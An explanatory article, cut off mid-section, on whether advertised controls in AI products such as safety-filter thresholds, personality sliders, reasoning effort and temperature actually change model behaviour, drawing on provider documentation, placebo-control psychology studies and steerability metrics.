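# Do advertised controls on AI systems change what the systems do?

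## AI settings and what it means for one to work

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, and almost every product built on one has settings. A chatbot may have a menu of personalities, a slider for how long it thinks, or a switch for how strictly it blocks offensive material. Software developers who rent the same models over the internet get more settings. A control, or setting, is anything a person can adjust that the seller presents as changing how the AI system behaves.

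Some controls do what their labels promise, some do only part of it or something else, and a few do nothing. A control that appears to work but has no effect on what it is supposed to change is called a placebo control, after the non-working "placebo buttons" in some lifts and at some pedestrian crossings. Moving a slider and looking at the result is not enough to tell these cases apart, because a language model's replies vary between attempts even when the settings stay the same.

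Several parties may come between an advertised control and what the system does. The provider makes the model, the operator builds a product on it, and the user uses the product. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the developer who trains a model is generally neither the business that serves it nor the person who types the questions. OpenAI, however, is both provider and operator of ChatGPT. An insurer whose help desk runs on someone else's model is only an operator, and its customers see only the controls the insurer chose to show them.

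### Five kinds of control

Safety levels set how readily a system blocks objectionable material. *Safety settings*, Google's guide for developers who use its Gemini models, lists four levels that a developer can choose for each category of harm, such as harassment or hate speech. They are Off, Block few, Block some and Block most. A safety filter, which is a classifier separate from the model's own refusals, rates the probability that content is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high. Block few stops only content rated high, while Block most also stops content rated medium or low. The default on Gemini 2.5 and later models is Off, but Google always blocks some material, such as content that endangers children.

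Personality settings change the manner of an AI system's responses. A ChatGPT user can pick a base style, such as Professional, Candid or Quirky, and then adjust individual characteristics. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists these as warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, with each set to More, Default or Less.

Reasoning effort controls how much a model "thinks", or writes out intermediate working, before or while it answers. Anthropic's *Effort*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Higher levels take longer and cost more, but Anthropic presents them as more thorough.

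Temperature is a number that flattens or sharpens the probabilities a model uses to pick its next piece of text. Google's *Content generation parameters* recommends a starting value of 1.0 and says that higher values can bring "more diverse or creative results". Mistral, a French provider, recommends low temperatures for mathematics and high ones for brainstorming, but warns that raising the temperature can make the output less accurate.

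System-prompt options let an operator or provider write standing instructions or choose them from a menu. These instructions go before the user's messages. For example, a sample program in Google's *Safety and content filters* uses the system prompt "Be as mean as possible."

### Where each control acts

A model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, about four characters on average. At each step, the model uses the system prompt, the conversation, and the reply so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces a stop signal or the reply reaches a length limit. Many current models first produce reasoning in this way, then use it as part of the input for the answer.

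Each kind of control acts somewhere along this loop. A system prompt changes the instructions, which are part of the text from which the model computes its probabilities. Personality settings probably do the same. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* reported that they likely extend the custom instructions users could already write. Temperature acts on the sampling, after the model has computed the probabilities and before the software draws a token. Reasoning effort changes the amount of working. A safety level acts on a separate filter around the model, which inspects what goes in and comes out. Google states that its filters form a barrier and do not directly influence the model's behaviour; when a filter blocks a reply, it deletes the content and sends nothing back to the model.

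Google's sample program applies two of the controls to one request. The system prompt is an instruction to be mean, the filters are set to the strictest threshold, and the user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter rates the reply as medium for harassment and blocks it. By Google's definitions, the same reply would have gone through at the most lenient threshold short of Off. Both controls worked, but a user who saw only the empty reply could not have known that the system prompt had any effect.

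These categories sometimes overlap. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and says that the main effort parameter shapes the prompt the model receives, so effort works at least partly by changing the instructions. In ChatGPT, changing the thinking level can also change the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a user who selects GPT-6 gets GPT-6 Sol at every level from Instant to Extra High, but GPT-6 Astra at the Pro level. A better answer at Pro may therefore come from a better model rather than longer thinking.

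### The causal effect of a setting

To say that a control works is to make a causal claim. The causal effect of a setting is the difference in behaviour between two of its values when everything else is the same. Let S be the setting, with 1 for high effort and 0 for low, and let Y be something measurable about the reply, such as whether it solves a maths problem correctly. The effect is then

E[Y | do(S=1)] − E[Y | do(S=0)]

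E is the average over a set of requests and over the random draws that go into each reply. The "do" notation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, means that somebody fixed the value of S from outside. Without it, E[Y | S=1] is the average among replies produced at high effort, for whatever reason someone chose that setting.

The reasons matter a good deal here. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* advises users to raise the effort level for proofs, competition-level coding and other complex tasks, and to leave it alone for simple questions. Anyone who follows this advice brings harder problems to the higher setting. Suppose that people who choose low effort bring four easy problems for every hard one, and people who choose high effort bring the reverse. With invented success rates, the result could look like this:

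| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 90% | 95% |
| Hard problems | 40% | 60% |
| Average among people who chose the level | 80% | 67% |
| Average on one shared set, half easy and half hard | 65% | 77.5% |

High effort improves results on both easy and hard problems, yet the people who chose it get results 13 percentage points worse than those who didn't. When both settings are tested on the same set of problems, high effort does 12.5 points better. This second figure is the causal effect for that set's mix of easy and hard problems. The effect would be 5 points if all the problems were easy and 20 if all were hard.

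People who use different settings may differ in more than the difficulty of their tasks. ChatGPT's Plus subscribers can choose Medium and High, but OpenAI reserves Extra High for its Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, whose customers may well use ChatGPT for other kinds of work. OpenAI also warns that after a user reaches a limit on thinking, ChatGPT may continue with another model. A tester can avoid these problems by choosing the setting, sending the same requests under each value, and keeping the model and instructions fixed.

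When one menu changes two things, what to hold constant depends on the question. Choosing Pro in ChatGPT changes both the model and the amount of thinking. The change of model is part of the effect if the question is whether choosing Pro gets better answers, but it confounds the comparison if the question is whether more thinking does.

### Three questions about any control

Whether a control works depends on three things: whether the setting reaches the model (or the filter, for a safety level), whether behaviour then changes, and whether it changes in the promised direction and amount without altering anything else.

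A setting can reach an AI system without noticeably changing what the system does. For example, a temperature change may alter every probability the software samples from and still leave the answer to "What is two plus two?" the same. A tester who sees no change therefore does not yet know whether the setting failed to reach the system or reached it and had no noticeable effect. A reliable change in behaviour when the tester varies only the setting is stronger evidence, because the setting must have reached something that affects behaviour.

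A change in behaviour also does not show that a setting works as labelled. The setting may change the named quality too much or too little, which is miscalibration, or it may change another quality as well, which is a side effect. OpenAI's descriptions are unusually helpful because they state what should stay the same. Reducing warmth should make the tone more neutral while keeping "the same response length and completeness", and the characteristics as a group should not affect ChatGPT's capabilities. A cooler reply that was half as long would contradict the description, even though the tone had changed as advertised.

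Side effects can be easy to miss. OpenAI illustrates the two ends of the warmth setting with sample advice on preparing for a job interview. Both replies are 26 words long, but the cooler one recommends researching the company and confirming logistics, and the warmer one mentions neither. Counting words would not reveal that difference, though a job applicant might notice it. The samples are illustrations, not measurements, and OpenAI makes its promise about completeness only for the Less option.

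### How controls fail

A control can fall short in at least six ways. The examples here are invented.

- It is disconnected: a homework app displays a "creativity" slider but never sends its value to the model.
- Something stronger overrides it: a user picks a playful personality, and the operator's system prompt demands formal language.
- It is too weak to matter: moving "brevity" from 1 to 10 takes three words off a three-hundred-word answer.
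- It acts on the wrong quality: an "accuracy" mode makes the replies sound graver and leaves the number of errors where it was.
- It works only in some contexts: a profanity switch cleans up English replies but not Portuguese ones.
- It changes under an unchanged label: a "deep thinking" button buys a minute of reasoning in March and, after an update, ten seconds in June.

Providers' documentation contains counterparts to most of these. *Thinking Mode*, from the Chinese provider DeepSeek, states that setting the temperature in this mode has no effect and triggers no error. Thinking mode is on by default, so a developer who sets a temperature and changes nothing else has a disconnected control. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* describes a model that also ignores custom temperatures, but returns an error if a developer tries to set the penalties for repeating words. An error is better for anyone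 who relies on a setting, because it at least shows that the setting doesn't work.

OpenAI says that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious replies, may override or weaken the personality a user has chosen for ChatGPT. It also says that the personality does not affect everything ChatGPT writes. For example, a user who selects Friendly and asks for Python code will get plain code. Both limits are sensible, but a tester who tried the personalities only on coding tasks could wrongly conclude that the setting has no effect.

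An effort setting can work and still disappoint someone who wanted it to change a different quality. Anthropic's general description lists the text of the reply among the things that effort affects, but its notes on Claude Fable 5.2 say that effort barely changes reply length and tell developers to control length through the prompt. OpenRouter, a gateway (software that forwards requests from applications to models), has a setting called "verbosity" that sets Anthropic's effort level on Claude 4.6 and newer models. A developer who lowered verbosity on Fable 5.2 to get shorter replies would therefore mostly get less reasoning.

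Providers often keep a setting's label while changing what it does, perhaps because they replace their models so often. Anthropic warns that a given effort level does not produce the same amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 as on Claude Sonnet 5. A request that leaves effort unset runs one level lower on Claude Opus 5.5 than on Claude Opus 5. OpenAI tells business customers that the model behind the Instant label can change, and its *ChatGPT release notes* for 26 October 2026 announced that some users' default presets might now give a different model at a different thinking level. The controls can still be useful, since "high" can still mean more than "medium" after every update, but a test result applies only to the model tested and the date of the test.

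The same failure can also have different causes. It may be a bug, such as a misspelled parameter name. It may be deliberate, as with DeepSeek, which ignores temperature and says it does so to keep existing software that sends the parameter running. Or the control may work as the engineers built it but do less than the marketing department claimed. An experiment on the system's behaviour can establish that a slider has no effect, but an investigator needs the code, the provider's records or an admission to learn why.

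## Why users' impressions cannot show that a control works

When psychologists and interface researchers tested how far users' impressions can be trusted, people often failed to notice that buttons, sliders and "AI" features did nothing. Using a control for a while to see whether it seems to help is therefore an unreliable way to judge it, though it is the easiest.

### Buttons in the street and the lift

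The best-known placebo buttons are at pedestrian crossings, but whether they work depends on the city. CBS News' *'Door Close' Buttons On Most Elevators Don't Actually Work* cites a New York Times report that New York had deactivated most of its crossing buttons as computer-controlled signals became more popular. In Seattle, most buttons do register a request for the walk signal. One press is enough, according to the Seattle Department of Transportation's *One Push of the Button Will Do* (2010), so pressing again does nothing.

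Some crosswalk buttons work only at certain hours. HowStuffWorks (2016) describes signals that turn to "walk" automatically during the day but need a push at night, when there are fewer pedestrians. Someone testing such a button would conclude that it was fake at noon but that it worked at midnight.

Claims about the door-close buttons in lifts are harder to verify. WHYY's *Streetsplainer* says that most are disconnected or need a firefighter's or repairer's key, while HowStuffWorks lists the story about the key as an urban myth. Karen Penafiel, of a lift-industry trade group, told the New York Times that riders cannot make the doors close any faster. US law requires the doors to stay open long enough for someone with crutches or a wheelchair to get in, but a button could still work after that minimum time. CBS News repeats a report that some workplaces installed dummy thermostats and then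 received fewer complaints about the temperature. The report is plausible but anecdotal, and it does not show how many office thermostats are fake.

Cities never removed many of the crossing buttons that stopped working, which makes them rather like the temperature parameter that DeepSeek's thinking mode accepts but ignores. It is hard to tell that a button doesn't work, because the light eventually changes whether or not anyone presses it. To find out, a pedestrian would have to compare the wait with and without a press, many times and at the same hour.

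### Langer's lottery tickets

The psychologist Ellen Langer told CNN that placebo buttons "do have a psychological effect", because taking some action makes people feel in control. In 1975, she had named this feeling the illusion of control, which means expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds justify.

In the most famous of Langer's experiments, described by Clark and Wohl (2021), office workers bought $1 lottery tickets that were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven workers chose their card, and 26 took the card the experimenter gave them. The experimenter later asked to buy the tickets back. Monson, James and colleagues (2024) report in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* that the workers who had chosen were twice as likely to refuse, and that they wanted $8.67 for a ticket, compared with $1.96 in the other group.

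This result has not held up well. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) cites a 1995 article that reports four failed attempts to reproduce it and related findings. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and concluded that choosing does not cause an illusion of control. In one experiment, people who picked their own lottery numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.45 for people who received random numbers. Langer's office workers may simply have liked the player on their card, or feared they would regret selling a winner. Monson and colleagues then tested 3,064 people with three boxes, one of which held a prize. About 22% gave the boxes unequal odds, whether or not they had chosen a box.

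Another of Langer's findings has held up better when repeated. In a 1975 experiment by Langer and Roth, people guessed the results of coin tosses, and those who were right more often at the start thought they were better at guessing. *Outcome sequences and illusion of control* (2022) reports the same pattern in an online repeat, but with a smaller effect. Early luck could mislead users of AI settings in the same way. If someone switches a chatbot to high effort and the next two answers happen to be good, they will probably credit the setting.

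### A slider that shuffled the feed

Social-media settings resemble AI settings more closely than crossing buttons do, because their effects are a matter of judgement. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave people a Twitter feed with a slider for the popularity of the posts. The slider worked in one version and randomised the feed in another. People were more satisfied when they had a slider, whether it worked or not. The random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, according to Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*.

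Vaccaro and colleagues also interviewed people about what they saw. When posts did not fit the setting, people easily found reasons why they fitted after all. They also often took responsibility for the mismatch, and they did so with both working and random controls.

A control that does nothing is especially hard to discover when users blame themselves for bad results, because they explain away the evidence against it. A ChatGPT user who selects a high thinking level and gets a careless answer may decide that the question was badly worded, rewrite it, and get a better answer. The user has learned something about wording questions but still doesn't know whether the thinking level has any effect.

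The effect was not universal even in 2018, when Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing social media controls made little difference to how satisfied people were with their feeds. People often relied on tricks such as scrolling quickly instead of the controls.

### The 2025 experiment

Hsu and colleagues, who included Vaccaro and two other authors of the earlier study, set out to learn why a random slider would please anyone. They considered four explanations:

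- Expectations: people expect the slider to improve the feed, use it, and then see the improvement they expected.
- Clicking: people have learned to associate clicking with satisfaction, so any click that changes something pleases them.
- Sovereignty: people like having a control available, even if they never touch it.
- Randomness: a shuffled feed is more varied than a chronological one, so the "placebo" slider really does improve it.

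The researchers analysed results from 762 US adults from a nationally representative panel. Each person browsed one of five versions of a Twitter feed for 60 seconds.

| Version | What it did | People | People who used the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No setting | Showed posts in order of time | 66 | – |
| No setting, random feed | Showed posts in random order | 66 | – |
| Working slider | Showed posts at one of seven levels of popularity | 254 | 80 (32%) |
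| Placebo slider | Showed one of seven random portions of the feed | 226 | 64 (28%) |
| Swap button | Swapped the first two threads in the feed | 150 | 43 (29%) |

Both sliders were inactive until someone used them, so people who never used them saw the same chronological feed as people who had no slider. This let the researchers separate the effect of having a slider from the effect of using one.

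The largest difference in average satisfaction, between the working slider and the random feed with no setting, was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers put the probability that this difference was below 0.45 points at 96%, and their results were also compatible with no difference. By their estimate, the placebo slider's average gain over having no setting was therefore at most 0.13 points, compared with about one point in 2018.

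Three of the four explanations failed. Neither the swap button nor the random feed made people noticeably more satisfied, which counts against both clicking alone and randomness as explanations. People who had a slider but never used it were no more satisfied than people without one, which counts against sovereignty.

Only expectations predicted the effect on people who used a slider. They felt slightly more in control, and people who felt more in control were more satisfied. Using the placebo slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%. About 70% of people never touched their slider, so the average hardly changed.

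Using the placebo slider multiplied the likelihood of a high score for feeling in control by an estimated 1.5, and using the working slider multiplied it by 1.3. The plausible ranges for these estimates overlap, so the difference is not evidence that the placebo felt better. But the scores clearly did not distinguish the working slider from the placebo.

The argument that expectations explain users' impressions rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. The researchers did not ask people what they expected, because asking can change expectations. People also chose whether to use the slider, so those who used it may have differed from those who did not. The researchers adjusted for some likely differences, such as familiarity with social media, but they could not adjust for every difference.

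### Why the two results differ

Hsu and colleagues suspected that their effect was smaller than the one found in 2018 because their methods were different, so they ran follow-ups that brought back parts of the original design. They recruited regular Twitter users, had some try several versions in a row, and included a slider with no explanation beyond the word "Popularity". The combined results covered 123 people who browsed their own feeds. Around two thirds of those with a slider used it this time, but average satisfaction with the working slider was still the same as with no setting.

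One remaining difference was how participants got new posts. The 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, and participants had to move the slider to see others. Even the random slider brought up new posts. In 2025, people could get them by scrolling. If this explains the gap, much of the original one-point gain was not a placebo effect, because the random slider did something useful that its label did not describe. Hsu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

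A newer experiment suggests that offering a control can also make people judge content more harshly. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed everyone identical posts from a fictional platform and offered half the participants a filter for toxic political content. Participants offered the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose to use it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who were never offered it. The researchers think the offer raised expectations and made people read the posts more critically.

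This makes complaints as hard to interpret as praise. A parent who turns on a strict safety level may start to notice every rude word and conclude that the filter is broken, while a parent who never opened the menu sees the same replies and is not bothered by them.

### Help from an AI that isn't there

Researchers have found similar effects when they tell people an AI is helping them. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to solve word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an AI would watch them through their webcam and adjust the difficulty. People who believed this rated their own performance higher, but the researchers found no significant effect on their error rate.

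In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues found that belief in a fake AI could change actual performance too. People did better and responded faster even when the researchers told them to expect the AI to do badly. Warning users that a feature may not work therefore does not reliably remove their expectations.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets in three rounds, using the same ordinary office mouse each time. They described the mouse as normal in one round, as enhanced by predictive AI in another, and as guided by the student's heart rate and sweat in the third. To make the story convincing, they staged a connection error and displayed a menu of AI parameters set to 100%.

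| | Ordinary mouse | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Missed clicks | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

Only the students' expectations changed significantly, not their later ratings of workload and usability. Using the usual questionnaires, von Felten and colleagues therefore found no placebo effect on the students' experience, but with 28 participants they could have missed a small one.

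In the interviews, however, most students reported noticing some form of AI support. They called the mouse with "predictive AI" smoother and faster, and one was pleased at not having to make "such large hand movements". Several students wondered whether the improvement came from practice. When the researchers asked at the end directly about deception, nobody had suspected any.

### From impressions to tests

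A control that does nothing can be hard to detect even if it has no placebo effect and leaves users no happier on average. Suppose a slider does nothing and a model gives good answers to 70% of requests at every position. A user who sends one request at the low end and one at the high end has a 21% chance of getting a good answer only at the high end. Out of a thousand users who try this, about 210 will see the slider appear to work. Another 210 will see the reverse, and some of them will blame the way they phrased the request.

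Many users also do not know what a setting is supposed to do. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) asked 75 people whether each of 35 Facebook settings existed, 11 of which the researchers had made up. About half the participants did no better than chance. In a separate part of the study, many people who looked at real settings misunderstood what they did. A user who is wrong about a setting's purpose may find it satisfactory or broken for reasons unrelated to whether it works.

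A provider that reports higher satisfaction after adding a control has therefore not shown that the control does anything. Higher productivity among its users would not show this either, since believing that an AI is helping can change how people perform. Someone who has just selected "high effort" might write a more careful request and get a better answer for that reason. This is another reason for a tester to send the same requests at each setting.

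Whoever compares the replies should not know which setting produced them. Even expert judges have expectations, and a judge who knows that a reply came from a "creative" mode may find creativity in it. Hsu and colleagues mention an "emotion meter" for writing that people considered accurate even though its readings were random. Hiding the setting removes the error that comes from such expectations, though judges may sometimes guess the setting from a reply's length or style.

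Users' impressions are still useful for deciding what to test. Some complaints about AI settings have been correct, and a sudden rise in complaints after an update is a good reason to run an experiment. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence, since all 28 students used a fake AI mouse without suspecting it was fake.

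## Turning an advertised promise into something measurable

An experiment can show that a control fails only if someone has first written down what the control should do. The label is rarely specific enough, so a tester also has to read the help page and any developer documentation. The written description needs to cover which behaviour should change, in which direction, by how much, in which contexts, and what should stay the same.

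The table fills these in for a vague setting and a precise one.

| | ChatGPT's warmth, set to More | Gemini's hate-speech filter, set to Block few |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Sounding sincere, kind and friendly | Blocking hate speech |
| Direction | More | Stricter than Off, laxer than Block some |
| Amount | Not stated | Everything rated "high" probability, nothing rated lower |
| Contexts | The current chat and new ones | Any request sent with the setting, and the reply |
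| What stays the same | ChatGPT's capabilities | The filters for other categories |

### A vague promise: "more warm"

OpenAI introduced the warmth setting in December 2025, when some users were complaining about the tone of its GPT-5.2 model, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI describes the More option as "Sound more sincere and kind, with a friendly tone", and says that ChatGPT "will try" to follow the chosen style. OpenAI doesn't specify how much warmer the replies should be, so one extra "good luck" at the end of a reply would arguably satisfy the description.

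Another promise on the same help page is easier to test. With emojis set to Less, ChatGPT should use none in informational responses, so even one emoji in an explanation of tax law would contradict the description. The promise about headers and lists is harder to test, because with these set to More, ChatGPT should add formatting "when it helps", and almost any result could fit that description.

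When a provider doesn't say how much a control should change replies, the tester has to set a minimum before seeing any results. For warmth, the minimum could be that people who compare 100 pairs of replies, without knowing the settings, pick the More reply as warmer at least 60 times. A control with no effect would average about 50. OpenAI's sample replies provide another standard. If raters see a clear difference between the two samples but none between real replies at More and Less, the setting does less than advertised.

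The tester should also try more than one reasonable reading of the label. A setting that makes replies friendlier but no more sincere partly fulfills the promise, while one that fails on every reading has a serious problem. If no possible result could contradict the wording, the tester should record that and test a narrower claim, identified as the tester's own. Failing that test would show that the control is weak, but not that the provider broke its promise. Consumer law determines whether a vague promise binds the provider.

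### A precise promise: a filter threshold

Google's definition of "Block few" is exact, so a single blocked reply with a "medium" rating would contradict it. Blocks are also easy to count, because a blocked request fails with the error code "safety", while prohibited content and attempts to bypass the filters have their own codes.

People who read only the label may still be surprised that the filter acts on how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would find the second sentence worse. An operator who expects "Block few" to stop the most severe material could therefore find that some of it gets through even when the filter works as documented.

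The same threshold can also block different replies in different products. In Google's cloud service, the filters give every reply a probability score and a severity score. For requests sent by software, the default is to block a reply if either score reaches the threshold. The web console uses only the probability score. One of Google's sample outputs is rated negligible for probability of hate speech but low for severity, which is a higher rating. At the strictest threshold, the software default would block that reply as hate speech, but the console would not. The cloud documentation also gives two different default thresholds, Off in one place and medium-and-above in another, so a tester should always set the threshold explicitly.

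The cloud service returns its scores, so a tester can work out which replies the filter should have blocked at a given threshold and compare them with the ones it did block. This tests the threshold thoroughly, but it doesn't test whether the scores are accurate. A filter that scored harmless recipes as hate speech and then blocked them all would pass. People have to label the content themselves to test the scores.

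### Choosing a measure

Counting is the best method when the promise is about something countable, such as words, emojis, headings or blocked requests. Counts are easy to make, and anyone can check them. Measuring warmth, formality or creativity requires a classifier, a model judge or human raters.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, used an automatic score called SocioT Warmth. It relies on GPT-2, an old and small language model, to estimate how likely a text is to follow different openings:

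warmth = log P(text | "My friend said") − log P(text | "The stranger said")

The full version also uses other pairs of people, such as a lover and an enemy. A high score means the text sounds more like something a friend would say. That is close to OpenAI's "friendly tone" but not the same as sincerity or kindness. For example, a reply full of slang might score well without being kind.

A model judge, which is a language model that rates replies according to written instructions, can apply almost any definition, including the provider's own words. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) describes a judge that rates warmth from 0 to 3 and separately labels whether the assistant has accepted a role such as therapist or friend. Without the separate label, a judge might score "I can be your therapist" as just a very warm reply.

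Testing a promise about tone means finding out how replies sound to people, but human raters are slow and expensive. The usual compromise is to have people rate a sample of replies and use their ratings to check a cheaper measure.

If a setting has several levels, the tester can also measure how much each step changes the output. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, instructions such as "formality: 2/7" and had a model judge rate the replies from 1 to 7. With a perfectly calibrated control, each step up in the instruction would raise the rating by one point. The average increase was 0.32, so going from 1 to 7 raised the rating by about two points instead of six. Their own method, which changes the model's token probabilities, reached 0.61. Some of the shortfall could come from the judge, since a judge that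 avoids extreme ratings would understate the effect of any control.

People notice poor calibration too. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants, using ordinary prompts, wanted a text cut by half and complained that the model "compressed to 20%". *GenCtrl* (2026) reports that models also overshoot when asked for a particular level of formality, and that calibration was poor even in a model with 14 billion parameters. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that control generally gets worse as the target becomes more specific. A promise of an exact amount is therefore more likely to fail, though it is also easier to test.

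If a provider offers only three settings, More, Default and Less, a tester has few levels to compare. Researchers can test more levels by writing their own system prompts. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) uses four prompts that range from minimal to extreme warmth.

### Checking the measure

Before using a measure to test a control, a tester should try it on texts for which the answer is known. If people write a warm and a cold version of the same advice and the measure gives both the same score, it will not detect the effect of a warmth setting either. The score should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the length of the text.

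Zhang and colleagues also compared their judge's ratings with those three of the researchers gave to 126 replies. The agreement was 0.41, which they call moderate, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is probably good enough to compare averages over many replies, but not to decide whether a single reply is formal.

The wording of a judge's instructions can also change its scores. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a formality judge scored 120 texts under three versions of its instructions. Scores from different versions correlated at 0.77 to 0.94, and 89% of texts moved by less than 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale. The judge therefore ranked texts fairly consistently, but a shift of 0.15 could easily be larger than the effect of the setting being tested. The same judge with the same instructions should rate every reply in a comparison.

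### How a poor measure gives the wrong answer

A working control appears to have no effect if the test doesn't measure what the control changes. For example, counting emojis would miss the effect of a warmth setting that makes replies more reassuring. Counting harmful replies could miss the effect of a working filter if the model already refuses every harmful request, because the filter then has nothing to block. To test the filter, the tester needs requests that lead the model to produce content near the filter's blocking threshold.

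Ibrahim and colleagues' results show how a poor choice of measure can hide a side effect. They trained five models to be warmer, then gave them two popular tests, one of general knowledge and one of mathematics. The scores hardly changed, except that one small model did worse on the knowledge test. But on four other sets of questions, about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warmer models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. A tester who used only the two popular tests would have concluded that warmth did not make the models less accurate. This warmth came from extra training, which is a stronger intervention than a setting. Warm system prompts had weaker and less consistent effects.

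A control that doesn't do what it advertises can still appear to work if the measure responds to something else. If a tester counts every failed request as a filter block, a few network faults at the strict setting will make the filter seem stricter. Similarly, a control that makes replies longer but no more accurate may get higher scores from a judge that treats length as a sign of care.

### Steerability as distance and direction

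A tester who measures only the promised quality cannot detect changes in other qualities. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures several qualities together. It treats each text as a point in a space with one dimension for each quality, and it studies steerability, which is how close a system's output comes to the point the user requested.

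Their space has four dimensions: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. A formula computes each one, and the researchers scale the results so that 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of a collection of 8,303 texts. For length, 0 is 78 words and 1 is 1,509 words. Reading difficulty ranges from US school grade 2.8 to grade 12.9.

Let z₀ be the original text's position, z* the position the user asked for, and ẑ the position of the model's rewrite. The steering error is the distance between the target and the result:

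steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

Chang and colleagues then split the gap z* − ẑ into a part e₁ that lies along the requested change and a part e₂ at right angles to it. These give two further scores:

miscalibration = ‖e₁‖ / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = ‖e₂‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction relative to the size of the request. Orthogonality measures side effects as the sideways movement relative to the distance the text actually moved. All three scores are 0 for a perfect rewrite.

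Suppose a user asks for a text to become 0.4 more formal and no harder to read, and the rewrite is 0.2 more formal and 0.3 harder to read.

| | Formality | Reading difficulty | Length of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested change, z* − z₀ | +0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Actual change, ẑ − z₀ | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0.36 |
| Remaining gap, z* − ẑ | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.36 |

The steering error is √(0.2² + 0.3²), or 0.36. Miscalibration is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, so half the requested change is missing. Orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.36 = 0.83, so the unwanted movement is 83% as long as the whole movement. The movement in the requested direction is 55% as long. These percentages add up to more than 100 because they are ratios of lengths, not shares of a total. The text moved at an angle of about 56 degrees from the requested direction. The unwanted 0.3 is about three school grades of difficulty.

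The scores need careful interpretation. A rewrite that became 0.6 more formal would also have a miscalibration of 0.5, so a tester should record whether the control overshot or undershot. Orthogonality depends on which qualities the tester includes and how the tester scales them. A model that returns the text unchanged gets a perfect score for side effects, even though it ignored the request. One model in Chang and colleagues' experiments did this on 13% of requests.

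### What Chang and colleagues found

The researchers tested 16 models from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen, all from 2025 or earlier. The main test had 2,048 requests, each asking for changes to three of the four qualities, such as making a text longer, slightly more formal and much easier to read. Because words like "slightly" don't specify an exact amount, the researchers sorted both the requests and the results into broad bands before scoring them. The unrounded scores in the example above therefore can't be compared directly with theirs.

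Side effects, measured by orthogonality, were severe in every model. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median orthogonality, 0.718, which means a typical rewrite was about 46 degrees off the requested direction. Its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for results picked at random. Larger models were better at changing a text by the right amount. Within the Llama 3.1 family, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the small model to 0.455 in the large one, but side effects hardly decreased.

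Some qualities tended to change together. When the researchers asked for a harder text without mentioning formality, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal too. Its error was 0.404 when asked to change difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when asked to change them in opposite directions. A control for one quality may therefore look accurate until someone also asks for a related quality to change in the opposite direction.

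Better prompts helped little. The researchers tried eight kinds on Llama 3.1 8B, including prompts that told the model to plan its edits and prompts that told it to change nothing else. The best prompt lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects stayed severe. Generating four rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest error worked better than any model's single attempt, so the model could produce good rewrites but rarely did. Extra training on two of the qualities cut the average steering error from 0.300 to 0.119, mostly by bringing the amount of change closer to what was requested. Average orthogonality was 0.147 before and 0.160 after, though texts the model had copied unchanged made the earlier figure look better.

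Some of these side effects may come from the formulas. Chang and colleagues measure reading difficulty with the Flesch-Kincaid grade:

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

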